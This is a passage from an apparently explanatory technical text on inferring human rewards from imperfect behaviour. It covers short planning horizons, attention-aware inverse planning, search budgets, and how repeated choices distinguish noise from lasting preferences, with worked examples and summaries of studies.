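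This is good evidence that the assistance worked, but weaker evidence that it worked by correcting false beliefs. The assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which would probably help someone who understood the physics perfectly but reacted too slowly. Such a player's actions might also look better suited to a slower game. Reddy and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that people know the real physics but can't plan with it quickly enough, which would be a bound on their planning rather than a false belief. The study also didn't infer anyone's reward, since the researchers took the players' goals from the game.

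### Inverse rational control

In many tasks, people and animals can't fully see the state of the world, so their errors also depend on what they think they have seen. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow, 2019) assumes that an agent acts optimally according to its own internal model of a task, even if that model is wrong. The model has parameters for the rewards, the effects of actions and the reliability of the senses.

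The method first trains neural networks to act well for every combination of parameters in a chosen range, so that the researchers don't have to solve a new planning problem for each guess at the parameters. It then searches for the parameters that make the recorded trajectories most probable. Because the researchers can't see what the agent perceived, the method fills in the most likely observations and uses them to reconstruct the agent's beliefs at each moment.

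They tested the method on simulated agents doing a task from neuroscience, in which an animal steers through a virtual world towards a "firefly" that flashes briefly, and gets a reward if it stops close enough. In a one-dimensional version, the true parameters fell within the 95 per cent confidence intervals in almost all cases, and in two dimensions the reconstructed beliefs closely matched the agents' actual ones. However, the parameters in these tests described movement and noise, not reward. In the 2020 version of the paper, they also inferred a simulated agent's reward function.

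These agents belonged to the family of models that the method searches, so the tests can't show whether real animals belong to it too. Daptardar and colleagues acknowledge that a fit to real data would not establish this either. They also say that inferring both rewards and dynamics is ill-posed in general, and solvable only when the model is constrained enough. *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (Straub, Koeppl and colleagues, 2023) adds an explicit model of noise in the senses and muscles, and evaluates its method on two classic control tasks and two human behavioural tasks.

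A demonstrator's false belief may also disappear while we observe her. Reddy and colleagues assume that a player's beliefs stay fixed, which is reasonable once she has practised but not while she is still learning the controls. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies demonstrators who act badly at first and improve over time. It considers learners whose average loss compared with the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero, and learners who converge to Boltzmann choice. The paper proves guarantees for some methods of inferring the reward and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

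## Modelling limited planning and attention

A demonstrator with no false beliefs can still choose badly if she considers only part of the problem when planning. She may look only a few steps ahead, leave some objects out of her plan, or settle for the first plan she finds. If we know how she reduces the problem, we can assume that she solves the reduced version well and look for the reward that makes her behaviour sensible in that version.

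### How a short look-ahead changes a route

A planner with depth $h$ compares actions by the rewards of the next $h$ steps only:

$$G_t^{(h)} = \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k\, r(s_{t+k},a_{t+k}).$$

She plans again after each step, so the window moves forward with her. Engineers call this a receding horizon.

Suppose a walker plans only three steps ahead, with a discount factor of 0.9. From her home, a shop worth 3 to her is three steps up High Street, and a market worth 10 is four steps along Mill Lane. The market can also be reached in three steps from a turning two steps up High Street. At home, she considers only the shop, because the market is too far away, so she sets off up High Street. At the turning, the market is close enough to consider. Its discounted value there is 8.1, against 3 for the shop, so she turns off and reaches the market in five steps instead of four.

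An exponential discounter who planned the whole route and still preferred the market on reaching the turning would have taken Mill Lane from the start. Temptation doesn't explain the route either, because this walker gives up the near reward once the larger one comes into view. But a false belief explains the route as well as a short horizon does, as it did for the cyclist, because the walker may have learned about the market only from a sign at the turning.

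What we can infer from each step depends on the planning depth we assume. If the walker has a depth of 3, her first two steps give no evidence about how much she likes the market, because she hadn't considered it yet. Her turn shows that $0.81\,m > s$, where $m$ and $s$ are the values of the market and the shop, so the market is worth at least 1.23 times as much as the shop. A method that assumes full planning would count the first two steps as evidence against the market.

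Lowering the discount factor doesn't have the same effect as shortening the horizon. Suppose the walker can have 1 immediately or wait two steps for 4. She waits, because $0.81 \times 4 = 3.24$. If she can have 1 immediately or wait three steps for 10, she takes the 1, because the 10 is outside her window. For a discounter who looks all the way ahead, the first choice requires a discount factor above 0.5 and the second requires one below 0.47. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, prove the general point in a few lines: the weights of a short horizon drop to zero after $h$ steps, and the powers of a discount factor never do. (This is a different group from the Kim and colleagues who worked with declared allowances.)

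### When a short horizon fits better for another reason

In large-scale route prediction for Google Maps, Barnes and colleagues found in 2024 that a receding horizon of ten steps predicted routes at least as well as an infinite one. It would be natural to conclude that drivers look about ten steps ahead. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a reason for caution. Their expert plans optimally with a discount factor $\gamma_0$, but the researcher fits the reward with a smaller one, $\gamma$. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the resulting policy loses no more than

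$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{|\mathcal S|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{2\delta}} \;+\; \frac{\gamma_0-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max},$$

where $N$ is the number of observed state–action pairs, $|\mathcal S|$ the number of states, $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ the number of policies that some reward in the allowed class makes optimal at $\gamma$.

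The first term is the error from estimating the reward with limited data. It grows with $\gamma$ and shrinks as $N$ increases. The second is the error from planning over too short a horizon, and it disappears when $\gamma$ equals $\gamma_0$. With little data, an intermediate $\gamma$ can give the best policy. Xu and colleagues therefore choose the horizon by cross-validation, and report that their experiments on four tasks support the theory. The expert in this theory is far-sighted, so a short horizon that predicts well on new data may be due more to the size of the dataset than to the demonstrator.

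### One reward, several depths

A single planning depth is probably too simple a model of people. Experimenters have found that time pressure can make planning shallower (Keramati and colleagues, 2016) and that people may stop exploring a sequence of choices once it leads to a large loss (Huys and colleagues, 2012). Kim and colleagues therefore let depth vary with the situation. Their method, SC-AIRL, builds on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL; Fu, Luo and Levine, 2018).

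AIRL trains a policy together with a discriminator, a network that estimates whether an action came from the participant or from the policy. SC-AIRL uses the form

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{r(s,a)}}{e^{r(s,a)} + \pi(a\mid s)},$$

so training the discriminator also trains the reward $r$. The policy then learns to earn more of that reward, which makes its actions harder to distinguish from the participant's.

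Standard AIRL uses one policy with an unlimited horizon and adds a shaping term to the reward. SC-AIRL omits this term. Over a window of $h$ steps, shaping adds up to $\gamma^h\Phi(s_{t+h}) - \Phi(s_t)$, which would put a value for what lies beyond the window into a reward that all depths share. The method then has two stages, which the researchers carry out for each participant:

1. Train one policy $\pi^h$ for each depth, all with the same reward. The discriminator compares the participant with an equal mixture of these policies.
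2. Keep the policies and the reward fixed, and fit a router $p(h\mid s)$, a network that gives the probability of each depth in each state. The router's aim is to make the participant's recorded actions as probable as possible under

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a\mid s) = \sum_h p(h\mid s)\,\pi^h(a\mid s).$$

Training the router together with the reward gave worse predictions.

Depth has a weaker meaning here than in the walker's case, because each policy also has a critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow after the window ends. If her critic correctly valued the river path at 10, the cyclist who looks one leg ahead would compare $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ with 8 and take the river, as a perfect planner does. Kim and colleagues show that if every critic were exact, training would on average give every depth the same signal. The depths behave differently because the critics learn from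 limited practice and are partly wrong. An inferred depth therefore measures how much a policy relies on rewards it has collected rather than on its critic's estimates, which is only a stand-in for how far a person looks ahead.

### The two human datasets

In the first dataset, 52 people played 5,803 episodes in which they guided a figure across a series of roads within 30 seconds. The model's depths were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps. In the second, which Lee and colleagues published in 2024, 47 people played 4,089 episodes in which they drove a car along a three-lane highway and tried to overtake all the other cars. The depths ran from 12 to 24 steps, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. The researchers kept some maps and traffic scenarios out of training and tested the models on those.

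Accuracy in the table is the share of moments at which the participant took the model's most probable action. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the participant's action, so lower is better. Behaviour cloning copies actions without inferring a reward.

| Model | Crossing, accuracy | Crossing, log loss | Highway, accuracy | Highway, log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
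| Standard AIRL | 0.549 | 15.67 | 0.629 | 4.42 |
| One depth throughout | 0.610 | 2.11 | 0.654 | 2.68 |
| Depth weights fixed within each episode | 0.617 | 1.66 | 0.675 | 1.74 |
| SC-AIRL | 0.647 | 1.58 | 0.718 | 1.51 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.689 | 0.95 | 0.794 | 0.62 |

SC-AIRL is the best of the methods that learn a reward, and its advantage holds across repeated training runs. But both games have five actions, and a model that gave each a probability of one fifth would have a log loss of 1.61, barely worse than SC-AIRL's. Standard AIRL's log loss is much higher because it sometimes gives almost no probability to the action the participant took. On the highway, participants pressed nothing at about 79 per cent of the test moments, so always predicting "nothing" would be more accurate than SC-AIRL.

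Much of the improvement also comes from averaging several policies, whatever their depths. In one highway training run, standard AIRL had an accuracy of 0.624. An equal mixture of SC-AIRL's policies, with no router, reached 0.688, and adding the router raised this to 0.720. Two thirds of the gain therefore required no information about when people look further ahead. The remaining third is better evidence that planning depth varies with the situation, since fixed weights fitted to each participant reached only 0.694.

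### Does better prediction mean a better reward?

Behaviour cloning predicts best in both games without using a reward, so predictive accuracy alone can't show that a reward is right. SC-AIRL's rewards also differed little from standard AIRL's. For the average participant, the correlation between them was about 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 on the highway, roughly the same as between two training runs of the same method (0.80 to 0.88). SC-AIRL's better predictions must therefore come mainly from the planner and the mixture. If standard AIRL's reward was wrong, SC-AIRL's is probably wrong in much the same way.

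The discriminator's formula raises a further problem. If training made the model indistinguishable from the participant, $D$ would be one half everywhere and the reward would equal $\log \pi(a\mid s)$, which fits any behaviour perfectly. Standard AIRL uses a shaping term to separate the reward from this quantity, but SC-AIRL has removed that term.

However, the reward that SC-AIRL learned differs partly from the participants' habits. Kim and colleagues divided the crossing game into ten kinds of situation, by road zone and by how close the cars were. The reward favoured moving forward over waiting in all ten, although participants waited more often than they moved forward in six. We would expect this mismatch if people want to get across and wait only because cars are coming. It might also arise because the reward network was small and never fitted the data fully.

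The researchers trained the policies on both the learned reward and a reward of their own, given at the end of each episode. In the crossing game, the added reward was positive for getting across and negative for a collision or for running out of time, and on the highway it was −50 for a crash. Part of the simulated pedestrians' caution therefore comes from the researchers and not from the participants' data. The paper presents the learned reward as a description of one participant in one environment, and does not call it the true reward or apply it where the environment works differently.

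### Does the inferred depth describe the person?

The deeper highway policies brake more and accelerate less, which is consistent with planning further ahead. When each policy drove alone, the deepest had a crash rate 8 to 10 percentage points lower than the shallowest.

The link to participants' personalities is less certain. On the highway, people who scored higher on a questionnaire for motor impulsivity shifted more towards the deeper policies when a car was close ahead. The correlation was 0.29, or 0.42 after allowing for game scores. In the crossing game, more impulsive people shifted more towards the shallower policies near cars, but that correlation, −0.18, could easily be chance. Kim and colleagues suggest that impulsive people make the same adjustment as everyone else, but more strongly. More anxious people had less variable depths in the crossing game, with a correlation of −0.30,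 but this weakened to −0.23 and lost statistical significance after allowing for score. The highway shift also varied considerably between training runs on the same data.

Jarrett and colleagues describe such estimates as projections. Fitting picks out whichever planner in a chosen family behaves most like the person. It therefore assigns a planning depth even to someone who never plans by looking a set number of steps ahead.

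### Leaving objects out of the plan

A person may also look far enough ahead but overlook things. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a driver who chooses at the start of each episode which objects to represent. She then follows the plan that would be best if only those objects existed. The chosen set $C$ is her construal, a term from work by Ho and colleagues (2022) on how people simplify problems.

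The driver wants a construal that leads to good driving but contains few objects. Its value is $V(s,\pi_C) - |C|$, where $V(s,\pi_C)$ is the return that her plan really earns in the full world and $|C|$ is the number of objects. She may also be biased towards noticing or ignoring certain kinds of object. If $\phi_i(C)$ counts the objects of kind $i$ in the construal and $\lambda_i$ is her bias towards noticing them, she chooses $C$ with probability

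$$\pi_\lambda(C\mid s_1) \propto \exp\Big(V(s_1,\pi_C) - |C| + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\phi_i(C)\Big).$$

We see how she drives but not which construal she chose, so the probability of a trajectory is a sum over all of them:

$$P(\tau\mid\lambda) \propto \sum_C \pi_\lambda(C\mid s_1)\prod_t \pi_C(a_t\mid s_t).$$

This averages over a persistent error, which here is the construal. The driver draws a new construal for each episode, but her biases stay the same. The method estimates those biases by maximum likelihood from all her trajectories together, and it takes the reward as known.

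### Which biases leave a trace

The first experiments used a simple grid. The driver receives a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, −10 for hitting a traffic cone and −100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the episode. Ice carries no penalty, but the car slips to one side on 40 per cent of crossings. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers, each with three biases drawn at random between −50 and 50. They generated 125 trajectories per driver, five in each of 25 scenes, and estimated the biases from the trajectories. The estimates were accurate for ice and cones but much less so for parked cars.

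The model's formula explains the difference. Consider one object, with the rest of the construal fixed. If ignoring it would cost the driver $\Delta V$, her log odds of including it are

$$\Delta V - 1 + \lambda.$$

Suppose a cone stands in her way and is easy to avoid, so that $\Delta V$ is about 10. With a bias of −5, she notices it 98 per cent of the time; with a bias of −15, she almost never does, so we can infer a good deal about the bias from her driving. A parked car directly in her way has a $\Delta V$ of about 200, because hitting it turns a gain of 100 into a loss of 100. Even at a bias of −50, her log odds of noticing it are 149, so she always does. If the parked car is well off her route, she may overlook it, but she drives the same way whether she notices it or not.

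We can thus measure a bias only in scenes where the stakes are roughly the size needed to cancel it. In one of the paper's examples, a driver with a bias of −10 crosses a first patch of ice but avoids a second, where a slip could send her into parked cars. With a bias of −100, she crosses both. A researcher who wants to estimate a bias should therefore collect trajectories from scenes with a range of stakes. The biases most likely to cause serious accidents are the hardest to estimate from ordinary driving, because danger makes people pay attention.

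### Fitting an ordinary reward to an inattentive driver

Banerjee and colleagues tested whether an ordinary reward model could explain the same driving without modelling attention. They generated 100 trajectories from a driver who tended to ignore ice, in a scene with two patches of ice between cones. They gave the reward model the true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice. It could also adjust its Boltzmann beta, its probability of acting at random, and its discount factor.

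Even the most flexible version fitted poorly. The real driver crossed the two patches about equally often, while the fitted driver crossed the first and largely avoided the second. The fitted driver was also more erratic and sometimes failed to reach the goal. This is probably because the real driver, who is inattentive, treats ice as dry road, whereas the fitted driver knows it is slippery and needs a bonus to cross it. If the patches carry different risks, no single bonus makes the fitted driver cross both equally often.

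This failure occurs because the model allowed only a few possible rewards. With a separate reward for every action in every state, it could have matched how often the driver took each action. But it would still not have captured how her choices are connected, since a driver who leaves ice out of her plan at one patch will also ignore it at the next.

### Attention in recorded traffic

To test the method on a larger problem, the researchers chose ten scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. Computing the best plan for every construal would have taken too long, so they took one driving policy already trained on full scenes and hid all but one of the other vehicles from it. Each choice of visible vehicle gave a different construal, 166 in all, and they simulated 40 drives with each to measure how well it worked.

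The biases now concerned motion, such as a tendency to notice approaching vehicles. The researchers simulated 215 drivers with 80 trajectories each, about 12 minutes of driving per driver, and the method recovered the biases reliably. In a separate test, more than 12 minutes of data brought little further improvement.

These results show that the calculation works at a realistic scale, but not that people drive this way, because Banerjee and colleagues used the same policy and the same rule for choosing construals to generate the data and to interpret them. Real drivers presumably notice more than one other vehicle, and their attention shifts during a journey. The paper lists tests on human behaviour, changing construals and joint inference of rewards and attention as future work. Joint inference is the hardest of these for our purposes, because if the reward is unknown, a driver who hits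 a cone may have overlooked it or may not mind hitting it.

### Planners who stop searching early

Other researchers limit the search for a plan rather than the plan's contents. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2020) model agents that search for a plan, stop early, carry out what they have found and then search again. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2024) treat the amount of computation as a hidden quantity, the latent inference budget, and infer it together with the agent's goal.

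A search budget can produce the variation in depth that SC-AIRL's router has to learn. Suppose a walker can consider at most 14 positions before she moves, starting with the nearest. If every junction has two roads, she can look three legs ahead, because $2+4+8=14$. If every junction has three, she can look only two legs ahead, because $3+9=12$ and the next leg would add 27. With a model based on depth, we would infer that she had become more short-sighted, even though her budget is the same in both places. If the budget stays the same for a whole trajectory, we average over it as we do for any other persistent error. If she draws a new one whenever she replans, we average within each stretch between plans and multiply the results.

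*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) applies this kind of inference to robots that must learn a task from one to three demonstrations. It represents the demonstrator's intention as a short program, such as one that puts utensils in a pot in order of size. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, proposes candidate programs. A planner works out how likely the demonstration would be if each program were the true intention.

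They assume that the demonstrator makes two Boltzmann choices. She first picks a strategy, such as the order in which to move the objects, and then a movement that carries it out. Each choice has its own beta, so a person can choose strategies well but move clumsily. The probability of a demonstration is again a sum, this time over all the strategies it could be carrying out.

The model judges a strategy by how easy it is to carry out, and not by its single cheapest movement. If the planner proposes movements $\tau$ with costs $c(\tau)$, the strategy's effective cost is

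$$F = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta c(\tau)}\,\mathbf 1(\tau)\big],$$

where $\mathbf 1(\tau)$ is 1 if the movement works and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one strategy succeeds on a tenth of attempts at a cost of 1, and another always succeeds at a cost of 2. With both betas at 1, their effective costs are 3.3 and 2, so the demonstrator picks the dependable strategy 79 per cent of the time. A model that looked only at the cheapest movement would expect her to prefer the other one.

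The planner also looks for strategies that the demonstrator could have used but didn't. A detour doesn't suggest that she wanted something along the way unless a more direct plan was available to her.

On simulated object-moving tasks, the inferred programs were correct more often than programs the vision-language model produced without the planner's scores. The table shows how often the programs led to success in new scenes.

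| Tasks | Demonstrations | With planner's scores | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 30% | 19% |
| Spatial | 3 | 59% | 22% |
| Spatial with conditions or counting | 3 | 24% | 14% |

On a real robot arm, the method found the right intention for three of four tasks, whether it saw one demonstration or three. Success in new scenes rose from 42 to 57 per cent with the extra demonstrations. Without the planner's scores, the method never found the right intention, and its success rate after three demonstrations was 10 per cent. Four tasks are too few for precise estimates, but the difference is large enough to show that the scores help to identify goals. Since the comparison removes the scores entirely, it doesn't show whether two betas describe human demonstrators better than one.

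## Testing which error model produced the data

Several of the planners described so far can explain the same ride. To choose between them, a researcher needs data for which they make different predictions. The share of travellers who take each road at a junction is often not enough. With Gumbel shocks, for instance, noisy utility and noisy action predict the same shares for any single choice. A whole trajectory also shows which combination of choices each person made, and error models that predict the same shares often predict different frequencies for these combinations.

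### Two junctions

Suppose each traveller passes two similar junctions and at each one chooses between a fast road (F) and a scenic road (S). At both junctions, 80 per cent of travellers choose F. This could be because everyone prefers the fast road but makes a step error 20 per cent of the time, or because each traveller chooses one kind of road before setting out and keeps to it.

| Trajectory | Independent step errors | Preference drawn once |
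|---|---|---|
| FF | 64% | 80% |
| One of each | 32% | 0% |
| SS | 4% | 20% |

If travellers keep to one kind of road, about six trajectories are enough on average to favour that account by 20 to 1. If they make step errors instead, the first trajectory with one road of each kind shows that they don't keep to one kind.

### Two populations that agree at two junctions

The comparison is harder with real travellers, who probably have lasting preferences and also make mistakes. In population X, half the travellers choose F with probability 0.95 at every junction and the other half with probability 0.65, the same figures as Ana and Ben. In population Y, everyone follows their own preference with probability 0.835, but 5.3 per cent of people prefer the scenic road.

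If the errors in X are Boltzmann errors, every traveller there prefers the fast road, and a navigation app could safely recommend it to all of them. In Y, that recommendation would be wrong for about one traveller in 19.

For X, we average over the two halves:

$$P(FF) = \frac{0.95^2 + 0.65^2}{2} = 0.6625, \qquad P(SS) = \frac{0.05^2+0.35^2}{2} = 0.0625.$$

The remaining 27.5 per cent of trajectories contain one road of each kind. In Y, such a trajectory requires exactly one error, whichever road the traveller prefers. If $e$ is the error rate, then

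$$2e(1-e) = 0.275, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{0.45}}{2} \approx 0.165.$$

Let $q$ be the share of people who prefer S. The overall share of F is $(1-q)(1-e) + qe$, which equals 0.8 when $q$ is about 0.053. So Y also produces 80 per cent F, 66.25 per cent FF and 6.25 per cent SS. Even with a million two-junction trajectories, we could not tell which population we were observing.

A third junction separates them:

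| Scenic choices out of three | Population X | Population Y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.60% | 55.25% |
| One | 28.95% | 33.00% |
| Two | 12.30% | 8.25% |
| Three | 2.15% | 3.50% |

In X, SSS comes almost entirely from the careless half, who choose the scenic road three times in a row with probability $0.35^3$, or 4.3 per cent. In Y, 88 per cent of SSS trajectories come from people who like the scenery.

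These differences are small, so we need many trajectories. Each trajectory multiplies the odds between X and Y by the ratio of its two probabilities. If X is the truth, the logarithm of that ratio averages

$$\sum_k P_X(k)\log\frac{P_X(k)}{P_Y(k)} \approx 0.0144,$$

where $k$ is the number of scenic choices. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.00, so expected odds of 20 to 1, measured on this logarithmic scale, require 208 trajectories. If Y is the truth, they require 214.

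About 210 trajectories is therefore a reasonable minimum, but with that many, the wrong population would still look more probable by chance about one time in nine. Reducing that risk to one in a hundred would take nearly 800. The calculation assumes that we know the exact probabilities for both populations. If X is correct and we fit Y's two parameters to the data, the required number rises by a little over a tenth.

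### What *n* repeated choices reveal

X and Y illustrate a general rule. Let $p$ be a traveller's probability of choosing F, which varies between travellers but stays the same throughout a trajectory. If her errors are independent given $p$, she chooses F $k$ times in a row with probability $p^k$. Across the population, the probability of that run is the average $\mathbb E[p^k]$, the $k$-th moment of the distribution of $p$. We can write every other pattern in terms of these moments. For example,

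$$P(FS) = \mathbb E[p(1-p)] = \mathbb E[p]-\mathbb E[p^2].$$

So $n$ repeated choices reveal only the first $n$ moments of the distribution of choice probabilities. X and Y have the same first moment, 0.8, and the same second moment, 0.6625, but their third moments are 0.566 and 0.5525.

A population with $K$ groups has $K$ choice probabilities and $K-1$ free shares, which makes $2K-1$ unknowns. We therefore need at least three repeated choices to separate two groups and five to separate three. With three junctions, we could fit a two-group model without assuming how the groups differ. Given enough data, the fit would give equal shares with choice probabilities of 0.95 and 0.65 for X, and unequal shares with choice probabilities of 0.835 and 0.165 for Y.

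The rule's assumptions are also testable. If each traveller's $p$ stays constant, FS and SF must be equally common. If travellers switch from fast to scenic more often than the reverse, something changes along the route, such as the scenery or their patience. When 80 per cent choose F at each junction, at least 64 per cent must choose FF, because $\mathbb E[p^2] \ge \mathbb E[p]^2$. A lower figure would suggest that travellers alternate for variety, which no mixture of constant probabilities can reproduce.

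But the moments only describe how often people choose each road, so they can't show whether someone who chooses F 65 per cent of the time is careless or nearly indifferent.

### Hidden types when the choices differ

Trajectories seldom contain the same choice several times. Economists have studied what we can learn from sequences of different choices when the population consists of a few hidden types. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2006), in *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, start from a result by Hall and Zhou (2003) for two types who respond independently on each of $T$ occasions. Each type may behave differently on each occasion, so there are $2T+1$ unknowns, and the joint distribution of the responses imposes $2^T-1$ restrictions. Two occasions give three restrictions for five unknowns, and three occasions give seven restrictions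 for seven unknowns. Hall and Zhou proved that three occasions are enough to identify the unknowns and two are not.

The published paper, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, extends this to agents who choose repeatedly in changing circumstances. The researchers call the observed circumstances covariates, and the weather or the kind of junction would be examples. In their simple case, three periods are sufficient under these conditions:

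- The state changes in the same way for all types once they have acted.
- The covariates take at least as many values as there are types.
- A change in the covariates affects the types' choice probabilities in sufficiently different ways.

Covariates help because each sequence of covariate values provides its own restrictions. With $d$ possible values and $T$ periods, the number of restrictions is of order $d^T$, so five kinds of junction over three periods give about 125. The last condition keeps us from counting redundant restrictions. Suppose there are three types, and rain lowers each type's chance of taking the scenic road by the same ten percentage points. We would then learn nothing new about how the types differ from a comparison of wet and dry days.

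The simple case also assumes that the current choice can depend on the previous one only through the current state, and that any state can follow any other in a single step. A road network violates the second assumption, because a cyclist can reach only the neighbouring junctions. Kasahara and Shimotsu relax these assumptions in other results. If the previous choice directly affects the next one, they need at least six periods, and behaviour must follow a fixed rule that uses only one step of history.

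Longer trajectories are needed because habit can resemble a lasting preference. A traveller who takes the scenic road by accident may keep taking scenic roads only because she took one last time. Over two or three junctions, travellers like her would produce the same long runs of F and S as a population with different tastes.

When the conditions hold, we can recover the share of each type and its choice probabilities without assuming a formula for those probabilities. The recovered types are unlabelled, so someone still has to decide which one is careless. We also still have to infer a reward from each type's behaviour, with the usual ambiguity from shaping.

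### Separating errors from changes of preference

Psychologists have run experiments on the same question. In a true-and-error model, a person has a true preference on each occasion and sometimes responds against it by mistake. Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, considers someone who makes the same choice between A and B twice within a block of trials, with other questions in between. The model assumes that her true preference stays the same within a block but may change between blocks. If she truly prefers B in a share $p$ of blocks and errs with probability $e$, then

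$$P(BB) = p(1-e)^2 + (1-p)e^2, \qquad P(AB)=P(BA)=e(1-e).$$

Replacing the blocks with different people gives population Y. In either case, the rate at which people contradict themselves reveals the error rate, and we can then work out how often each preference occurs. Birnbaum gives two examples in which people choose B 60 per cent of the time:

| True preference | Error rate | AA | One of each | BB |
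|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 40% | 16% | 48% | 36% |
| B in 63% of blocks | 11% | 30% | 20% | 50% |

The first person always wants the same thing but is very unreliable, while the second is fairly reliable but her preference changes. A method that used only the 60 per cent figure could not tell them apart.

Ignoring combinations can also hide irrational preferences. *Individual true and error model* gives the example of a person whose preferences among three options, A, B and C, are always circular. In 66 per cent of cases, she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the other 34 per cent, each of these preferences is reversed. A standard test for consistent preferences adds her probability of choosing A over B to her probability of choosing B over C, then subtracts her probability of choosing A over C. The result must lie between 0 and 1. Hers is $0.66+0.66-0.34=0.98$, so she passes,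 although her preferences are never consistent.

Birnbaum points out that data can contradict the true-and-error model, for example if AB is much more common than BA. But with one choice and two repetitions, the test has little power against other explanations. Some $p$ and $e$ fit the table perfectly whenever the two kinds of reversal are equally common and people are at least as consistent as independent choices would make them. Population X meets both conditions, so it would pass as a true-and-error population, and detecting it requires a third repetition.

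To use the model, the researcher must also specify how long a preference lasts. The model treats a change of mind within a block as an error. For changes between blocks, the evidence is strong in some cases. Birnbaum reports that he and Bahra found people who gave opposite answers to all 20 questions in two different blocks. If the answers were independent draws with constant probabilities, each would reverse at most half the time, so the probability of 20 reversals would be at most about one in a million.

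Preferences may also drift gradually, in which case blocks far apart in time differ more than neighbouring ones. A researcher can check for this by comparing the real order with randomly shuffled orders. *MARTER* (Birnbaum and Wan, 2020) models both drift and random errors.

### An experiment in which no reward fits the choices

Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, applied the true-and-error model to choices between gambles. In one question, people could draw a ticket from either of two urns:

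| Prize in dollars | 96 | 90 | 14 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets in the first urn | 90 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Tickets in the second urn | 85 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

The first urn gives at least as good a chance as the second of winning any given amount or more, so economists say that it stochastically dominates the second. Anyone who prefers more money to less should choose the first urn, however she feels about risk. If a person chooses the second urn, no reward that increases with money can explain her choice, so we can study her errors without first knowing her reward.

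The participants, 43 students in one study and 59 in another, attended two sessions a week apart. Each block contained two questions of this kind among many others. Ten participants later played one of their chosen gambles for real money. The median participant chose the worse urn 69 per cent of the time.

Birnbaum and Bahra use invented participants to explain the analysis. Jane and Joe each complete 20 blocks and choose the worse urn about equally often:

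| | Worse urn twice | Once | Never | Share of all choices | Estimated error rate | Expected number of blocks with two errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane | 2 | 9 | 9 | 33% | 0.34 | 2.3 |
| Joe | 4 | 4 | 12 | 30% | 0.11 | 0.3 |

Jane contradicts herself in nine blocks, so she is very error-prone. Mistakes alone would lead her to choose the worse urn twice in about two blocks, as she does. Joe contradicts himself in only four blocks, so mistakes can't plausibly explain why he also chooses the worse urn twice in four blocks. The best estimate is that he truly prefers the worse urn about a quarter of the time.

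By this reasoning, 86 of the 102 real participants truly violated dominance in at least some blocks. The median participant did so in 88 per cent of blocks and had an error rate of 17 per cent. The model fitted seven participants poorly. One of them chose the worse urn 20 times out of 21 in one question but only three times in the other, perhaps because the better urn was easier to recognise there.

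This is strong evidence of a systematic bias, but it depends on a question whose answers have a built-in ranking. The two roads have no such ranking, so a repeated choice of S could reflect either a bias or a preference.

### Noise that looks like a bias

The opposite mistake is to infer a bias that doesn't exist. *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice* (Bhatia and Loomes, 2017) shows how this can happen when two kinds of noise combine. In the paper's model, a person's utility for $x$ dollars is $x^\alpha$, so she avoids risk when $\alpha$ is below 1 and seeks it when $\alpha$ is above 1. Her $\alpha$ varies from one choice to the next (preference noise), and she then makes a Boltzmann choice with a beta of 1 (response noise).

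She can take 5 dollars for certain or toss a coin for 10 dollars or nothing. Suppose her $\alpha$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.4 and 1.4, with an average of 0.9. She prefers the certain 5 dollars on 60 per cent of occasions, yet she takes the gamble slightly more than half the time (53 per cent, according to the paper). A few values of $\alpha$ show why:

| $\alpha$ on this occasion | Utility of the gamble minus that of 5 dollars | Chance of taking the gamble |
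|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.65 | 34% |
| 0.9 | −0.29 | 43% |
| 1.4 | 3.04 | 95% |

Response noise often overturns a person's preference for the certain amount, because the difference in utility is small when she prefers it. Noise rarely overturns her preference for the gamble, which may be much stronger. Both sources of noise are symmetric, but together they make a mostly cautious person look risk-seeking.

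Preference noise can also produce the same choices as probability weighting, the bias of treating small probabilities as larger than they are. Bhatia and Loomes consider someone whose weighting of probabilities varies but is correct on average. More often than not, she takes a 1 per cent chance of 10 dollars over a certain 10 cents, and a certain 9.90 dollars over a 99 per cent chance of 10 dollars. Psychologists usually attribute this pair of choices to a bias.

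They then generated choices from simulated people with both kinds of noise and fitted a model with response noise only. Very cautious people appeared less cautious than they were, while people who were neutral or mildly keen on risk appeared to avoid it. People who on average weighed probabilities correctly appeared to overweight small ones. When the fitted model had the right kinds of noise, its estimates were close to the truth.

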